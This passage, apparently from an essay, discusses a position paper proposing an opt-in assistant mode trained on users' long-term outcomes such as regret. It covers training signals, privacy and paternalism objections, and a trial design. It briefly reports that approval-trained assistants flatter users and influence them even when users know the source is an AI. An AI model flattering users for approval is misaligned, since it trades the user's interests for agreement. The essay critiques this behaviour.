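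I would start by having an independent party question the user at a random later time, and the developer would never train on the answers. This would probably catch false promises and much of the flattery, but not a lasting change in the user's standards.

### An opt-in mode trained on long-term outcomes

Anderson and colleagues want training to include long-term outcomes as well. In their position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they argue that providers should offer at least one widely available mode that aims for results such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals. Users would choose whether to use this mode, and whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them.

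The paper describes three training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping a user live with uncertainty. The second uses a model that predicts later outcomes from part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by their later outcomes. Helpfulness, truthfulness and support would be separate targets, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. The first two signals are themselves short-term proxies, so a developer would need to check them against real outcomes.

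One objection is that answers collected weeks later are too noisy and incomplete to train on. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already optimize proxies such as engagement without auditing their long-term effects. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that delayed answers would work better. If many users' answers train one shared model, random error matters less than bias in which users reply.

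Critics also worry about privacy, since a follow-up about a breakup or a job may reveal a lot. Anderson and colleagues want to collect as little as possible, and only from people who agree. This is realistic for a single question about regret, but harder if the assistant also watches for lost sleep or repeated reassurance-seeking, as they suggest, because that requires a record of the user's life across many conversations.

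Others would add roles and warnings to the product instead of changing how the model is trained. Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained for approval would keep working against those features. The experiments on flattery somewhat support this argument, because knowing that a reply came from an AI didn't protect people from its influence.

The objection about paternalism is the hardest to answer. A coach that pushes back has to rely on some view of what is good for the user, and people disagree about that. Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant give a short reason based on the user's own goals, and let the user overrule it or leave the mode. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. The freedom to leave also limits the mode, because a user who wants immediate reassurance can switch back to the concierge. I think that freedom is worth this limit, but the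 people most drawn to flattery may get the least help as a result.

The paper reports no trial of such a mode. Comparing people who use it with people who don't would be misleading, because people who ask for a coach may already be more ready to change. A provider could instead give a random half of the volunteers the mode immediately and the rest two months later, and have an independent party ask both groups about regret before the second group starts.
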